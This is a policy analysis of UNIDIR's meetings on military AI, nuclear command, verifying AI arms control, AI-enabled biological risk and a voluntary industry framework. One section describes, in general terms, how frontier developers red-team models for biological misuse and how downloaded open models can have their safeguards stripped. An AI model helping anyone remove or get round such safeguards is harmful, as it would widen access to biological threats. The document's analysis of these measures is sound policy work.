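Nuclear weapons were not on the Roundtable's initial list of subjects. In the 2024 policy brief, Afina and Persi Paoli use "proliferation" or "non-proliferation" five times, but they name no nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. One use refers to biases in data, two appear without explanation in a list of dangers, and two refer to AI systems reaching the wrong hands, as in a recommendation on the "proliferation to malicious actors of AI-enabled technologies with military applications". A diplomat who works on the Non-Proliferation Treaty could easily misread the brief, because to her the word means the spread of nuclear weapons. The abbreviation WMD appears only in a footnote, in the reference number of UNIDIR's lexicon for outer space.

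Governments did address the subject that month. The Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of the Seoul summit (REAIM 2024), calls in the fifth of its 20 paragraphs for stopping states, terrorists and other groups from using AI to "contribute to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction". It also calls for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

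UNIDIR wrote its brief for the same summit, so the difference probably comes from who chose the subjects. Most people at Bellagio came from industry and research, while governments agreed the Blueprint, and the United Kingdom, one of the summit's co-hosts, has nuclear weapons. Even so, little of the Blueprint is about WMD. Its fourth paragraph lists five military uses of AI that could deserve particular attention from policymakers, and nuclear command is not among them.

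The word "informing" extends the Blueprint's request well beyond the decision itself. If a program monitoring satellite data for the heat of missile launches reported an attack, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but she would base it on a judgement that no person had made. Under the Blueprint, people should also take part in reading the data. The Blueprint invites states to join but does not bind them.

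UNIDIR's advice to governments the following year was closer to the Bellagio brief. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina et al., 2025) includes nuclear command and WMD in its list of abbreviations, but mentions neither in its executive summary or the summary's table of recommended actions. The summary includes warnings about arms races, miscalculation and unintended escalation, which are most dangerous between nuclear powers, but does not connect these risks to nuclear weapons.

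### The Global Commission and the Korean ambassador

Nuclear command came up at the 2025 conference through the work of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Dutch foreign ministry had launched the commission at the first REAIM summit, with 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers, all serving in a personal capacity. UNIDIR gave it a panel on the first day. According to Afina and Mannsperger, one of the commission's four groups studied how AI might combine with WMD, looking at the integration of AI into nuclear command and control and at the concern that large language models could make WMD easier to obtain. The commission had not yet finished its work, so the conference heard about the topics it was studying but not its conclusions.

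Those came six months later, in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025). The commissioners wanted a binding treaty to keep "the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons" in human hands. HCSS, the Hague research centre that served as the commission's secretariat, quoted this in its account of an event at the United Nations that autumn. A treaty with that wording would be stronger than the Blueprint because it would bind the states that joined, but it would cover less. The president in the example above would comply with it because she authorized the launch, even if nobody had checked the program's warning. Izumi Nakamitsu, who opened the event, described one of the report's red lines more broadly, as preventing the integration of AI into nuclear decision-making. Read strictly, that red line would also cover the warning program.

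Nakamitsu urged states to take the matter up in the General Assembly and in the meetings that review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She thought it vital that AI policymakers and nuclear weapons policymakers both understand the risks where the two fields meet. Within weeks the Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command, but France and the United Kingdom voted against it, so a binding treaty that includes the nuclear powers seems unlikely soon.

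The commission and UNIDIR had some people in common. Giacomo Persi Paoli was one of the commission's experts and spoke at the same event. The Dutch and South Korean ambassadors, who had been on panels in Geneva in March, also spoke there. According to HCSS, Persi Paoli praised the report's advice for national governments and the idea of building responsibility into systems from the start. The remarks on nuclear weapons came from Nakamitsu and Michael Horowitz, an American commissioner who supported the binding instrument.

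On the closing panel in March, Si-jin Song, the South Korean ambassador, accepted that diplomats could draw on long experience of arms control. But he said that AI poses new problems, which frameworks designed for WMD may not fully address, and that governments should face the differences instead of covering them up with familiar analogies. His warning was about the rules for AI, not about AI in nuclear arsenals. Nuclear weapons often came up at the 2025 conference as a comparison. The headline of Maigné's article referred to AI's "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs.

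Nuclear arms control is an appealing model for AI because it is the best-known case of rivals limiting a dangerous technology. But its rules mostly apply to things that officials can count, such as warheads, missiles and kilograms of uranium. AI programs are harder to count because an army can copy one at almost no cost and keep the original.

### Joon Baek's argument about verification

Joon Baek of Columbia University worked through the comparison in a short talk, "Lessons from the Nuclear Weapons Age for Managing AI Development". Afina and Mannsperger summarise his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

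1. Arms control rests on verification, under the principle "trust but verify".
2. Nuclear work leaves physical traces that a rival can detect without the cooperation of the state it is watching.
3. AI leaves no equivalent trace. A machine that behaves intelligently may contain no AI, and a machine able to run AI may not be running any.
4. Examining the software directly would be the best check, but it requires an openness that the leading AI states do not have with each other.
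5. Of the three ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and computing power, only the last depends on hardware. Chips have serial numbers, few companies make them, and export controls already apply to them.
6. Verification therefore has to follow trust. For now, states should invest in confidence-building measures, which would gradually make stricter checks possible.

The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun illustrates the third step, since an observer would probably mistake its optimization software for AI. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because an inspector could find no targeting software on a drone with a powerful chip and its owner could install some the next day.

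This step holds for most AI on the battlefield, but it is much weaker for the largest general-purpose models. Training a model on 100,000 specialised chips, each drawing about a kilowatt, takes at least 100 megawatts of electricity, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment at a site of that size without anyone's permission. A rival could not tell from the pictures whether the chips were training a weapon system or a civilian one, but would know which site to ask about.

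Counting chips is also practical. Suppose a manufacturer's records show 100,000 chips delivered to a data centre, but the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. She would miss the diversion only if all 300 were among the 99% still there. The chance of that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a morning's work would very probably expose even a diversion this small.

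The inspector would still need the manufacturer's records and access to the building, and her method would miss unrecorded chips that had been smuggled in or made in an unmonitored factory. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips had been doing. To check that, a treaty could require developers to save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose one interval, repeat the training from the saved copy on the developer's declared data, and check whether the result was close to the next copy. This would bring back the difficulty in Baek's fourth step, because the developer would have to let inspectors work with its most valuable secrets, even if only inside a sealed room. No arms control treaty has used such a method.

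Quantity is also a less reliable measure of danger for AI than for uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. That figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model depends on the developers' skill. If better methods halved the computing required every year, a limit of 100,000 chips would after three years allow work that once took 800,000. The parties would have to keep renegotiating the limit.

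Baek's conclusion that trust must come first depends largely on his claim about traces. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, but from 1972 they could use satellites to check each other's compliance with limits on missile launchers. Rivals can start checking before they trust each other if they can see the evidence for themselves. Governments might therefore begin with large data centres, where some evidence is visible from outside, and follow Baek's slower course for software inside weapons.

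Counting chips would mostly affect the companies that rent out computing power and the frontier developers, few of whom came to the meetings in Geneva. Much military AI runs on small computers in vehicles, drones and headquarters, so counting chips would leave the meetings with the harder part of the problem.

### Rafael Grossi in Geneva

When Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke at the 2026 conference, he was dealing with a current case of verification without trust. The night before, the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum, after a war, that gave his agency a part in supervising what happens to Iran's enriched uranium. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Press Conference*, Grossi told reporters that "anything can work when two sides decide that they want something to be done" and ask the agency to verify it. One journalist reminded him that an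 Iranian minister had severely criticised him over an earlier report. The two governments had agreed to inspections because they wanted a deal, even though Iran had accused the inspector of taking sides.

The example only partly contradicts Baek's order of events. Iran already had a safeguards agreement with the agency, which has been measuring uranium for decades, whereas AI has no inspectorate and no agreed measurements. The work had not begun when Grossi spoke, and he repeatedly refused to predict how it would go. He pointed out that the agency has no comprehensive agreement with Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An inspectorate for AI would have the same gap if a leading AI state stayed out.

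UNIDIR had scheduled 40 minutes for its conversation with Grossi. He told the reporters that the subject would be "artificial intelligence and nuclear energy", which suggests nuclear power more than nuclear weapons. On an earlier occasion, UN News' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025) reported him speaking about using nuclear power to supply electricity for AI, using AI to improve nuclear technology, and a symposium that the agency was planning. The conversation in Geneva may have covered more, especially given the news from Iran, but UNIDIR has not published a written summary of it.

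Grossi was more direct about governing AI in an interview less than three weeks later. In *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), published by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, he said that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He argued that developments in Russia, China and the United States were too complex for anyone to put in one bag and pretend to manage. RIA Novosti's headline described him as opposing global control of AI, which is stronger than the remarks it quoted. He did want a practical approach based on some common criteria, and to work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, as his agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The next day, RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026) reported his view that humans should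 keep the final decision as AI develops.

These doubts carry some weight, because people who want an international agency for AI usually have Grossi's agency in mind, as R. David Edelman found in the conference corridors. Grossi was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General at the time, and Russia can veto the choice, so he had a reason to avoid proposing controls that Moscow might dislike and to pick a Russian company as his example. The example is also of limited help because Rosatom belongs to a state, and the agency's authority over nuclear material comes from agreements with states. A private AI developer has no such agreement behind it, and Grossi did not explain why a developer would give an international body any guarantees, or what would happen if it broke them.

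### The 2026 panel and the February briefing

UNIDIR's 2026 conference had one session devoted to the links between AI and other areas of arms control, titled "Convergence of AI with other disarmament fields". It lasted 57 minutes on the Friday afternoon, just before the diplomats' closing panels. The speakers were Naeem Salik of the Strategic Vision Institute, a Pakistani think tank that works on nuclear strategy; Artem Lomakin, a former fellow of the Arms Control Negotiation Academy; Edward Tsoi of AI Safety Asia; Amy Chang of Cisco; and Kazuo Noguchi of Hitachi America. The title does not specify the disarmament fields, though Salik's presence suggests that nuclear weapons were one of them. UNIDIR has not published a written account of what the speakers said.

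No session title in the conference programme contains the word "nuclear", "biological" or "chemical". If Grossi's conversation and the Friday panel had dealt only with weapons of mass destruction, they would have filled 97 minutes, or about a tenth of a conference that ran for about 16 hours excluding lunch. Those two sessions probably gave the subject much less time than that, since Grossi expected to talk about energy. Speakers in other sessions may have mentioned nuclear weapons in passing. In its own article about the two conferences, UNIDIR mentions deepfakes, cyber operations and autonomous systems, but no weapons of mass destruction.

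UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) describes a 90-minute online briefing on AI and the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the institute held on 10 February 2026. It was the third in a series that UNIDIR organised with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to prepare diplomats for the treaty's review conference that year. Switzerland sponsored the series, and the European Union funded the project behind this briefing. That project follows new technologies that could affect disarmament.

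The briefing followed the treaty's three pillars of non-proliferation, disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. In non-proliferation, an AI program could search satellite images for an undeclared nuclear plant, or help a government to hide one. Disarmament raises the question of nuclear command, since a state that fears a rival's AI-assisted targeting may be less willing to give up warheads. Peaceful use, Grossi's subject, includes reactors that supply data centres and software that helps to run reactors.

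The speakers were nearly all nuclear specialists. Ian Stewart runs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. Alice Saltini, then at the Rhode Island School of Design, has studied AI in nuclear command. Shota Kamishima works in Grossi's office at the IAEA. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR gave the opening remarks and her colleague Sarah Ruth Opatowski moderated. No company or government representatives spoke, although diplomats were the main audience.

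The June panel came closer to fulfilling Nakamitsu's wish that AI and nuclear specialists understand each other's risks. It brought together an expert on nuclear strategy, a campaigner for AI safety and employees of two technology firms. But five people shared 57 minutes, or about eleven minutes each without audience questions. None of them was a serving official, and the diplomats who spoke after them had two other subjects to discuss. None of the February panellists spoke in June, although Kamishima's chief was there the day before the panel.

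The division also matched the sources of funding. European governments paid for a briefing about a treaty that most of them wanted to protect, while Microsoft co-sponsored a conference about military AI. The two events shared UNIDIR staff, since Afina opened the February briefing and was the contact for the June conference. She and her colleagues could easily have brought the two groups together, for instance by inviting Stewart or Saltini to the Friday panel, or by asking one of the cloud companies to explain in February how it would know if a customer were using its computers for nuclear command.

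## Biological and chemical weapons in the discussions

As part of its 2026 AI programme, UNIDIR held an online session on biological weapons three days before the conference opened. It was the last of four 90-minute webinars called "Road to AISE26". Most of the 14 speakers came from universities, research centres and government bodies, and none worked for a company that trains frontier models. The written record consists of the titles of the talks and a short summary of each session.

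### Three webinars on military and frontier AI

The webinar of 29 May was about frontier AI systems and the dangers of using them in security work too early. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, spoke about securing access to frontier models. Marina Theodotou of the Center for Frontier AI Security presented a framework for national security decisions that compares a system's risk with an organisation's readiness. Eli Ocen, a UN youth delegate for Uganda, described a way to detect information threats across languages and media. The speakers also discussed whether existing rules are adequate for the offensive abilities of frontier models. UNIDIR's summary mentions cyber security and disinformation but not biology.

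Speakers on 5 June discussed intent, control and judgment. Adam Hepworth of the University of New South Wales argued that armed forces should command AI instead of trying to control it. Jovana Davidovic, who at the 2025 conference had questioned the need for a human to press the final button, considered whether AI agents end human judgment in the kill chain or move it elsewhere. Christopher Ankersen of New York University argued that AI now generates targets, whereas it once selected them, and that governance has to change as a result. Leslie Wellington Sirora of the Zimbabwe Center for High Performance Computing spoke about keeping a traceable record of systems that learn beyond their original training.

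The 9 June webinar was about small and middle powers. Bagus Jatmiko of the Indonesian Navy said that these states face two gaps, one in the debate on military AI and one in putting its conclusions into practice. Candy Moyo of South Africa's foreign ministry spoke about divisions among developing countries in the talks on autonomous weapons. Anum Khan of the Network for Security, Strategy and Technology asked what lessons the nuclear rivalry between India and Pakistan holds for confidence-building measures for military AI. Her talk was the only one in the series with "nuclear" in its title, and she used nuclear weapons as a source of lessons, as several speakers had in 2025.

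### The biosecurity webinar

UNIDIR held the biosecurity webinar at 13:00 on 15 June, the first day of the General Assembly's informal exchanges on military AI. UN meetings usually break for lunch at that hour, so delegates could have watched it, though probably few did.

The session covered two fears about AI and biology that are easily confused. One is that general-purpose models such as chatbots could help someone with little training make a pathogen. Such a person could already find a good deal of information in libraries, but would not know what to do when an experiment failed. A capable model can answer follow-up questions at any hour, as a patient expert would. Sceptics reply that a model's advice cannot replace laboratory practice, equipment or materials. Experiments are needed to measure how much difference a model makes, and the answer may change with each new model.

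The other fear is that a skilled scientist could use a biological design tool to create something more dangerous than what exists in nature, or something that detection systems fail to recognise. Researchers train these tools on data such as protein sequences and use them to propose new molecules, often for medicines, but a beginner would get little from them.

The two kinds of software need different safeguards. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Many design tools come from university groups that let anyone download them, and these groups can't cut off someone who is running their own copy. UNIDIR's summary added a third risk, that AI could spread false information during an outbreak, which might hamper the response whether or not the disease was natural.

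Peter Babigumira Ahabwe of Uganda's health ministry spoke about closing gaps in how governments oversee AI and biotechnology under the Biological Weapons Convention. Julius Cesar Trajano of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore spoke about Southeast Asia, where in his view governments treat AI and biotechnology too separately. In *Strengthening Transparency at the AI-Biotech Nexus*, Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony (2025) called for greater openness in both the life sciences and AI development, and stressed that the same tools can help detect and respond to outbreaks. Their longer report, *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed in December and includes policy options for Southeast Asia.

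Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, presented the AIxBio Global Forum. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, the forum's members include policymakers, biologists, specialists in biosecurity and AI safety, and experts from organisations that develop AI models. They try to agree on the risks, develop safeguards and promote national and international rules. No AI developer spoke at the webinar, and this presentation was its closest link to the AI industry.

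NTI has also proposed a way to restrict design tools. Under its *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a developer first judges how risky a tool is, then decides who may use it and checks that those people have a legitimate purpose and are not lying about their identity. Harmless tools can stay open to everyone, but people would use riskier ones through an online interface that lets the developer oversee what they do. NTI interviewed more than 20 people for the proposal. The main difficulty is that developers have to accept the trouble and expense, and scientists whose careers depend on others using their tools have good reasons to give them away. The framework also cannot recall tools that people have already downloaded.

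### Briefings for members of the Biological Weapons Convention

UNIDIR runs a second series of online meetings on AI and biology, for a different audience, with the convention's Implementation Support Unit, the small secretariat within the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. According to UNIDIR's *Technical briefs on emerging technologies and the BWC*, the meetings are meant to bring scientists and diplomats together and support the convention's working group, formed in 2022.

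The discussion on 26 November 2025 was about biological design tools. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists four speakers: Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe; Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa; and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork. Three of them set out their proposals in UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026).

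Nelson's proposals were the most detailed. The working group was drafting plans for a science and technology advisory mechanism, a body of experts that would tell member states about new developments. She wanted its first subject to be AI and the life sciences, because developers update models in weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. She also wanted voluntary codes of conduct to cover AI professionals. Existing guidelines, such as the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, mostly address laboratory scientists, but many people who now build biological models are computer scientists with no biosecurity training.

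Another of her proposals was a digital verification exercise, in which states would stage a simulated violation and see whether AI could find it in public information and trade data. This would be much cheaper than a mock inspection and would not require access to any factory. The exercise would also have to measure false alarms. If a program examined 10,000 laboratories, one of which was breaking the treaty, and it caught 95% of violators and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent laboratories, it would probably catch the violator but would also flag about 100 innocent laboratories. Each flagged laboratory would then have only about a 1% chance of being guilty. Such a program could suggest where to ask questions, but a government that treated its results as accusations would nearly always be wrong.

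Nelson also suggested that richer members count cloud computing and credits for using AI models as assistance. The convention promises its members cooperation on peaceful biology, and many poorer countries can't take part in AI research because they lack specialised chips. Lending them computing power over the internet would help, and the provider could still cut off a user who misused it, which it couldn't do after shipping the chips or publishing a sensitive model. But the recipients would depend on foreign companies, which would have to agree to provide the service.

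Otim proposed a safety framework for AI design tools, with common filters, levels of access, audits, definitions of what is off limits, and guidelines on developers' responsibilities. He wanted it to guarantee that poorer regions could use the safeguarded tools. Zakaria asked that the advisory body promptly share what it learns about design tools, so that states could find weaknesses in their own laws and ask for help.

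A briefing on 4 December covered cyberbiosecurity, the protection of biological data and automated laboratories from hackers, as UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025) announced. Trajano, who later spoke in the June webinar, proposed regional training centres and standards written jointly by biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists. Ryan Teo wanted states to encourage voluntary standards among companies that make DNA to order and to consider screening what they make, according to UNIDIR's *Panelists Recommendations* (2026). Zia Ashraf wanted the advisory body to assess these risks regularly.

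The briefing on frontier AI followed on 5 February 2026, four days before the working group's next session. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the speakers as Friederike Grosse-Holz of the European Union's AI Office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. No AI company took part. The Future of Life Institute is an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and does not sell models.

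UNIDIR's account of the briefing lists three proposed approaches without attributing them to individual speakers: regulating AI according to risk, overseeing it before problems appear, and cooperating internationally. Each speaker was to start from a concrete problem for the convention and suggest a way to deal with it. Grosse-Holz probably had the most practical experience, because her office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Two days before the briefing, SecureBio (2026), an American organisation that tests AI for biological dangers, had announced that the office had chosen it to develop such tests.

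A developer may have spoken to the treaty's members a week later. The United Nations' *BWC Industry and AI* (2026) is the timetable for a lunchtime side event of that name on 12 February, during the working group's session in Geneva, but it lists no speakers or organisers.

The working group was making slow progress. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, wrote in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) that it had used 50 of its 60 days. The share of the draft text that was agreed or close to agreement had risen in a week from about 60% to 75%, but the chair warned that the rest might be the hardest part. Guthrie had considered the headline "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop", which he thought too pessimistic but partly true. He blamed a few delegations, and wrote that only a handful of the diplomats present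 had been through earlier efforts to explain how scientific advice works. The advisory body that Nelson, Zakaria and Ashraf wanted to work on AI did not yet exist. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), delegates were still discussing who should appoint its smaller committee and how to keep its experts independent.

UNIDIR and the support unit held two more meetings on 20 and 21 August, alongside the working group's ninth session. One was about how to set up the advisory body. At the other, speakers presented tools that governments could use now or soon. RAND's Risk Index Observatory grades AI tools for biology by how dangerous they are, so that the most dangerous can be identified early without restricting the rest. Two Hamburg universities are testing whether AI can detect when a factory has replaced its usual bacterial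 strain with a harmful one, without revealing the company's secrets. UNIDIR (2026) called both meetings multistakeholder, but its report lists no AI company among the participants.

### Where chemical weapons come up

Chemical weapons are not in any session title from the two conferences and four webinars, or among the Roundtable's six themes. Afina and Mannsperger do not mention them in their report on the technology discussed in 2025, though it covers drones, disinformation and the conversion of civilian AI to military use. The Roundtable's members may have discussed them in private, and the 2026 panel on AI and "other disarmament fields" may have touched on them.

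Governments discuss AI and chemical weapons mainly at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China had led an OPCW workshop on AI and chemical safety, and that a Chinese government white paper mentioned the risks of AI for chemicals but not for nuclear or biological weapons. The OPCW also has the kind of scientific board that the biological treaty's members were still trying to create. Its 25 members serve in a personal capacity, and participants in UNIDIR's August meeting discussed the board as a model. There is therefore less need for UNIDIR's AI meetings to cover chemical weapons than biological weapons.

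### How frontier developers handle the risk

Frontier developers deal with biological misuse mostly through their own testing. As Trajano and colleagues noted, OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its future models would probably reach its "High" capability level in biology, meaning they could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. The following month, OpenAI applied the matching safeguards to a product as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a comparable threshold.

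Before releasing a model, the developer tests it with questions about laboratory work and asks specialists to try to get dangerous help from it. It may also compare how well beginners plan or carry out harmless tasks with and without the model. If the results are near the threshold, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and runs a separate program that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Its staff investigate suspicious accounts and protect the model from theft. Scientists with a legitimate need may be able to apply for fewer restrictions.

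The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether to release its own product, which is a clear weakness. Governments have begun to pay for outside testing. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its European work is part of a project that monitors whether AI widens access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. However, outside testing cannot stop people who download an open model from removing its safeguards.

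Paree Zarolia of Google spoke about red teaming at UNIDIR's 2025 conference. She could presumably have explained how the company tests for biological misuse, but Afina and Mannsperger report nothing from her on that.

### Specialisation or a gap

There is a good case for leaving biological weapons to the people who work on the Biological Weapons Convention. According to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, the convention has 190 member states, and only they can change its rules. Their diplomats have to consider much more than AI. Khotcholava (UNIDIR, November 2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the convention must also cover threats to agriculture and to materiel. A half-hour session at the June conference would have added little. Most of the companies there did not make the models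 in question, so Palantir or Kongsberg could say no more about whether a chatbot helps beginners in a laboratory than any other careful customer of an AI developer.

Open discussion can also do harm. A developer that explained exactly how its safeguards failed would teach people how to get round them, and UNIDIR broadcast its conferences publicly online. Developers already have more private places to talk, such as NTI's forum and their dealings with government testers. The industry was not avoiding the subject, as the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt*, the programme of an event on AI and biological threats, lists a panel of technology providers and independent evaluators, with Jordan of NTI on an earlier panel.

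Yet UNIDIR held no meeting where the treaty's members could be sure of hearing from a frontier developer. Companies attended its military AI meetings, which hardly covered biology, but its biological briefings included no AI companies. This matters because many of the briefing speakers' proposals concerned companies' conduct. Otim wanted filters and audits, and Nelson wanted codes of conduct and access to models. A developer on the panel could have explained which of these measures it already had, what they cost and where they failed. Diplomats who hear only from researchers and regulators may ask companies for something they cannot do, or praise them for something they have done for a year.

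Some questions also belong to both subjects. For example, an army's medical laboratory might ask a developer to relax its biological safeguards so that scientists can work on a vaccine. The convention allows research for protective purposes, so the request may be proper. But a rival state could not easily tell this work from preparation for a weapon, and might ask its own supplier for the same exemption. Whether the developer should agree, and whom it should tell, depends on military procurement, the convention and the design of the safeguards. None of UNIDIR's published programmes has a session on this question.

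A new international agreement is unlikely to settle such questions soon. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an agreement to control the use of AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". The working group's difficulty in agreeing even on an advisory committee partly supports his view. If he is right, developers' voluntary practices matter more, and so does the chance for governments to question them.

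On balance, the separation makes sense for negotiating and for most technical work, but it went too far in the briefings. NTI had already tried a remedy in 2025. *A Call to Action* (2025) describes its event, held alongside the working group, about what member states, private industry and civil society could each do. UNIDIR, whose new AI centre has made biosecurity one of its priorities, could easily do the same. The February briefing had four speakers in 90 minutes, which left room for a fifth from a company whose models the others were discussing.

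## Reports, the industry framework and the new centre

UNIDIR's work with companies has also led to several reports, a new research centre and a project to write guidelines for industry. Most of the reports advise governments, but the guidelines are for companies. UNIDIR is writing them with the UN human rights office under the title Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain.

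### The industry framework

The two partners announced the framework at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, but UNIDIR's accounts of what they announced conflict. A week after the summit, UNIDIR wrote that they had launched a framework that "sets out a practical and actionable set of voluntary guidelines", which suggests a finished document. Yet in the same article, UNIDIR appealed for collaborators to help develop it. On the project's web page, *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, last edited in August, UNIDIR calls the framework "proposed", describes its contents in the future tense and says the partners had launched "a programme of work" to develop it.

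Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, told reporters on 20 October that the institute was still developing the guidelines and would consult companies about them that week, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The February launch had therefore begun the project, and UNIDIR had not yet issued guidelines for companies to follow. On 28 October, UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) called a shared framework vital for states, because companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it.

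UNIDIR and the human rights office held their private meeting with industry just before the announcement. Participants discussed misuse, testing, how companies see the risks and whether this was the right time for a framework. UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors, and says others have chosen not to appear on the public list. Microsoft and Hitachi America are members of the Roundtable and spoke at both global conferences, so the project began largely among companies that UNIDIR already knew.

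Geiss announced broader consultations for October, which were to include defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors as well as governments, campaigners and academics. Subcontractors matter because a firm that labels training images, for instance, can affect what a weapon recognises without dealing with an army. The results of the consultations are not public.

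### What the guidelines might ask of companies

UNIDIR lists four stages at which a company's decisions matter: design, data practices, testing, and maintenance and support after deployment. It has not said what a company should do at each stage. The best guide is the document UNIDIR relies on most, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles place responsibility on companies, give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and call for victims to have access to a remedy.

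A company that follows the principles first adopts and publishes a policy. It then carries out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm that its business might do, acting on what it finds, checking whether this worked and telling people about it. How much the company must do depends on its connection to the harm. If the company caused or contributed to the harm, it should help to repair it. If a customer did the harm with the company's product, the company should use any influence it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if it has none. In a war, companies should also respect the law of war. According to the United Nations (2025), the human rights office has since 2019 run the B-Tech Project, which applies the principles to technology companies.

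For example, the company designing the vehicle-recognition program described earlier has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the program marks a vehicle as military. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) cites such thresholds as an industry choice that affects whether an army can obey the law. Suppose the newer version finds 97% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 8% of civilian ones, as in the earlier test. In a town with 50 military and 5,000 civilian vehicles, it would mark about 49 military vehicles and 400 civilian ones, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Now suppose a higher threshold reduced the errors to 1% of civilian vehicles but found only 91% of the military ones. The program would then mark about 46 military and 50 civilian vehicles. The company could make this change without retraining the program, and an officer who saw only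 the list of targets would not know anyone had made a choice. Under a useful guideline, the company would explain the setting to the buyer and show what happens when the buyer changes it.

On data, the company could record the location and date of the training footage and state which regions and seasons the footage does not cover. On testing, it could report errors on civilian and military vehicles separately and provide a list of known faults. After deployment, it could warn every customer when one of them reports a fault.

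The last stage is the hardest, because armies keep their operations secret. A company cannot check whether its product has harmed civilians if the customer will not tell it where the product is being used. Its contract could still require the army to report errors in a form that does not reveal its operations, such as monthly counts of false alarms by type of terrain. Few armies are likely to accept this unless several suppliers ask for it, which is a good reason for a common framework.

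Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons do not appear in anything UNIDIR has published about the framework. The final text could still cover them, since UNIDIR plans to build on the REAIM process, and the Blueprint from the 2024 REAIM summit covers nuclear decisions and the use of AI in proliferation. Under the framework, a supplier of data-analysis software could be asked, for example, to find out whether a customer intends to use it to warn of nuclear attack. The framework would be less useful against a general-purpose chatbot that helps a beginner make a pathogen, because its developer may have no military customers and so may not think the framework applies to it.

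### Why it is voluntary, and why a company might follow it

UNIDIR has no power to impose rules on companies, and the governments that do cannot agree on any for military AI. Even the Guiding Principles are not binding, and governments that began negotiating a treaty on business and human rights in 2014 were still negotiating more than ten years later. A voluntary text is also quicker to write and easier to revise, and companies are more willing to discuss their faults if they don't have to agree to a penalty for them. UNIDIR promises contributors that taking part does not imply endorsement or create any binding commitment.

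Armed forces could give the guidelines more weight by writing them into contracts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) describes procurement as the link between what armed forces need and what they can do, and says it includes dealing with industry before a purchase. If a defence ministry copied a guideline on known faults into a contract, a supplier that hid a fault would be in breach, even though the guideline itself remained voluntary. UNIDIR says it wants to clarify for governments what responsible procurement looks like. Its report on the 2025 regional consultations for REAIM includes figures on which assurances matter most to states when they buy different kinds of military AI.

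A common text would be especially useful to small buyers. A ministry that accounts for 1% of a supplier's sales can hardly insist on special terms, but 20 such ministries asking for the same clause would account for a fifth of its sales. The supplier would also spend less on meeting the clause, because it could prepare one set of documents for all of them.

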